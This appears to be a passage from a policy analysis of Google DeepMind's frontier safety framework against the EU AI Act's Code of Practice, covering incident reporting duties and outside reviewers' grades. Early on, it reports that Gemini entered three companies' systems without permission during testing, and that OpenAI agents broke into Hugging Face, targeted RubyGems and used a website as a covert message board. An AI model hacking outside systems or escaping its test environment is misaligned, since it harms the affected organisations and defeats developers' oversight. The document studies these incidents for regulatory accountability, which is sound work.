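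More is known about OpenAI's reporting. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no report on two other incidents, one in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and another in which they used a German-language website as an improvised message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report about RubyGems. Confidentiality evidently did not prevent the Commission from disclosing this, so it might answer the same question about Google.

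### Whether Google had to report it

If the intrusions counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, Google had five days from learning of Gemini's involvement to report it to the AI Office. Even if Irregular told Google on 31 July, the deadline was 5 August, three days after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect.

The chapter's text favours reporting and contains no exemption for tests. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and requires companies to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which expressly includes development before release.

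The Act is less clear about what counts as a serious incident. It defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks as such, and it is debatable whether a model under test counts as an AI system under the Act. The Act's wording matters because, under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority over any competing reading.

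Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face case, which appears to be the most serious of its known incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for a company that sells compliance training, questions whether the Act required OpenAI's report. In early September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

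Google's case is less clear than OpenAI's. Gemini entered three companies' systems without permission, which is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. But if it took nothing and stopped on its own, Google could argue that the breach was not "serious" and that none of the harms listed in the Act occurred. That argument is stronger under the Act than under the chapter, which sets a separate deadline for reporting cyberattacks. Google signed the Code, so it would need a good explanation for relying on the narrower reading.

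The AI Office could also learn of the intrusions through an updated Model Report. The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss involving a company's own model, or a similar model from a competitor, can be grounds for updating the report. Even if Google concluded that it owed no incident report, it would still have to consider whether the events in May, and those at the other three companies, had undermined its case for accepting Gemini's risks. If they had, the AI Office would be entitled to the updated Model Report.

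## How outside reviewers judge Google's framework against the Code

Outside reviewers have compared Google's framework with the Code's Measures but have not graded it against them. Reviewers who graded the framework used their own standards, so a low grade is not a finding that Google has departed from the Code. However, several complaints behind the grades concern things the Code also requires.

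### What the reviewers measured

The earliest comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used the third draft of the Code and came out before version 3.0 of Google's framework. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched documents from more than a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, with the draft. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters were largely asking for things the industry had already begun to put in writing. The researchers said they were not making any finding on legal compliance.

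METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is also descriptive. It shows which features twelve companies' policies share and lists Google among the nine that set capability thresholds, but it gives no scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has made the most direct comparison with the final Code. For the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), its staff compared the Code's Measures with each company's framework in tables covering the identification, treatment and governance of risk. They judged version 3.0 of Google's framework, though several of Google's governance entries came from version 2.0. For the summer edition (2026), they did the same with version 3.1 and added three American state laws.

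A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. The institute told them to use the Code as background, not as a marking scheme, and let them weigh the evidence as they saw fit. It then averaged their grades. On the institute's own scale, a C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or governance detail, and a B means a robust framework with minor gaps.

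SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, took its standard from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers noted that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions but left a proper mapping to future work. The standard is deliberately demanding, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. Google came fifth with 20%, just above the median of 18%. The wording the paper discusses from Google's framework matches version 3.0, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores show where Google stood before version 3.1.

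| Company | Institute's framework grade, winter 2025 | Institute's framework grade, summer 2026 | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Google | C+ | C | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | D+ | D | 16% | 16% |

Google's drop from C+ to C does not show that version 3.1 is worse than version 3.0. The panel had gained a member, its reviewers chose their own weights, and several of their complaints apply equally to the older text. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI member in a personal capacity, gives no score but calls the new version "a meaningful improvement".

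The two sets of ratings are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's four headings and drew on its evidence, so one would expect them to find similar gaps. They differ over Meta, which SaferAI put one point ahead of Google, a difference that means little on a scale that depends so much on judgement. SaferAI scored Meta higher because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and makes firmer promises about monitoring released models.

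### Coverage of risks

Google does best on the range of risks it covers. Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only one of twelve companies to cover all four domains they suggest: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. These match the four risks that the Code makes mandatory, except that automated AI research is narrower than the Code's category of loss of control. Google scored 43% on this criterion, second to OpenAI's 63%.

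In its 2025 tables, the Future of Life Institute objected that Google had not described a formal process for choosing its domains. In version 3.1, Google partly addresses this by listing what it considers, including a model's characteristics and tendencies, its own catalogues of risks, and outside research. It also says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain.

Google has not published those scenarios or the methods behind them, and the institute repeated that criticism in 2026. The Code requires companies to model risks with methods that are at least state of the art. Outsiders can see that Google models risks but cannot judge whether its methods meet that standard.

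Google also scored poorly on SaferAI's criterion for finding new kinds of risk, but no company scored above 10%. In version 3.1 Google promises to keep assessing whether other domains could produce significant or severe harm, much as it did in version 3.0, but it does not describe a procedure for doing so.

### Thresholds and the decision to continue

Reviewers most often ask Google for thresholds that an outsider could check. The Future of Life Institute found that Google had given neither a numerical nor a detailed verbal definition of severe and significant harm. Some of its rivals have put numbers on the harm they mean to prevent:

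- Anthropic, in its compliance framework, refers to more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage.
- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
- OpenAI sets the bar much higher, at death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

These figures describe the harm, not the point at which a model becomes able to cause it. Anthropic and OpenAI still define most of their capability thresholds in words, and every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Google is therefore behind its rivals in quantifying harm, which is the easier task, and like them it has difficulty specifying when a model becomes able to cause that harm.

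Version 3.1 did not address this criticism. The GovAI reviewer welcomed its new tier for significant harm because it makes Google act before a risk becomes severe, but found the line between significant and severe harm unclear. The reviewer also wanted to know which tests would show that a model had reached the new level for stealth and situational awareness, arguably the most important new threshold to get right.

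Google DeepMind explains its caution in the framework by saying that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". That is a fair reason not to state a precise probability of disaster, but it does not explain why Google leaves "severe" undefined. A company can choose a number of deaths or a sum of money as the threshold without any new science.

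The panel's other main complaint was that companies are backing away from promises to pause. One reviewer judged that Google had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for similar retreats. Version 3.1 partly supports the judgment about Google. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough before releasing the model publicly, but not before developing it further. Only the condition on protecting the model's weights applies to both public release and further development.

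Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting alternative in place. For Google, the Code already provides part of that alternative, because it allows further development and release only if the risk is acceptable, and Google cannot change that commitment by revising its own framework.

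Both sets of reviewers also object to companies taking competitors' weaker safeguards into account, as Google still does. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. That is a better argument for common rules, which the Code attempts to provide, than for letting each company adjust to its rivals.

SaferAI also marked Google down for discretionary language, such as saying that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new version of the framework states the conditions for accepting a risk more firmly, but it still uses "may" and "as appropriate" in many places where a reader would expect a commitment.

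### Safeguards and security

Reviewers judge the framework more favorably on security. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Google had named security levels without specifying the measures for each, because it expected those measures to change. Version 3.1 partly addresses this by giving examples of level 2+ measures. The 2026 panel said Google used RAND's levels well, and the GovAI reviewer thought the attention to insider threats was especially valuable. Even under version 3.0, Google scored 27% on SaferAI's measure of risk treatment, fourth of the twelve companies and above the median of 21%.

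There is also some evidence that the thresholds affect what Google does, and it is more persuasive than a promise in a framework. According to the institute's 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for help with cyber-attacks but had not reached the corresponding CCL. Google responded in the way an alert threshold is meant to prompt, by testing more often and bringing forward its safeguards.

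### Who decides and who checks

Google compares worst with its rivals on governance. SaferAI gave it 11%, the third-lowest score of the twelve, above only Magic and Cohere. The 2026 panel criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority", and the Future of Life Institute found no executive risk officer, board-level risk committee or audit function in version 3.1. The institute recommended that Google establish clear authority over decisions, appoint a risk officer and arrange an independent audit. This criticism has the firmest basis in the Code, because those recommendations closely follow the roles in Measure 8.1.

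Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model crossed an alert threshold. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the framework was working. The Future of Life Institute included these councils in its 2025 governance table. It labelled them as coming from version 2.0, but including them made Google's arrangements look more complete than they were in the version then in force. Version 3.1 names none of the councils. The unnamed body that now approves releases can also let Google skip the capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers.

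Other companies tell readers more about who decides:

| Company | Who decides on release | Outside or higher-level check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Board oversight, with no stated power over releases |
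| Google | An unnamed governance function | None described |

The panel also found faults in these arrangements, objecting, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can override their own advisers. But readers can raise that objection only because OpenAI has disclosed who has that power. The GovAI reviewer called Google's new governance section thin and noted that it also leaves out what happens when internal teams disagree.

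Reviewers also want Google to say when it will bring in outsiders, as Anthropic has done by committing to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google does use outside testers, and the institute's panel gave it a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. But the reviewers found no formal audit of Google's evaluations, and they thought that being paid by Google limited the testers' independence. Because the Code generally expects companies to use independent evaluators, the terms Google hires them on matter as well as how many it hires.

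### The limits of published text

All these reviewers worked mainly from documents that companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI add that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that doesn't keep its promises. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to identify a dangerous model.

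Google's framework mentions no internal channel for reporting safety concerns and no protection against retaliation, both of which the Code lists as signs of a healthy risk culture. Google would appear to have neither if judged on the framework alone, but it answered the institute's survey of companies and shared its unpublished internal whistleblowing policy. The panel still had doubts about how the policy works in practice, citing complaints of retaliation.

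None of these reviewers speaks for the AI Office, and Google's confidential submissions to the Office could answer some of their criticisms, such as those about missing thresholds, risk scenarios and responsible executives. Other criticisms concern rules Google has published, such as the allowance for competitors' weaker safeguards. Confidential submissions could answer those only by setting stricter rules.
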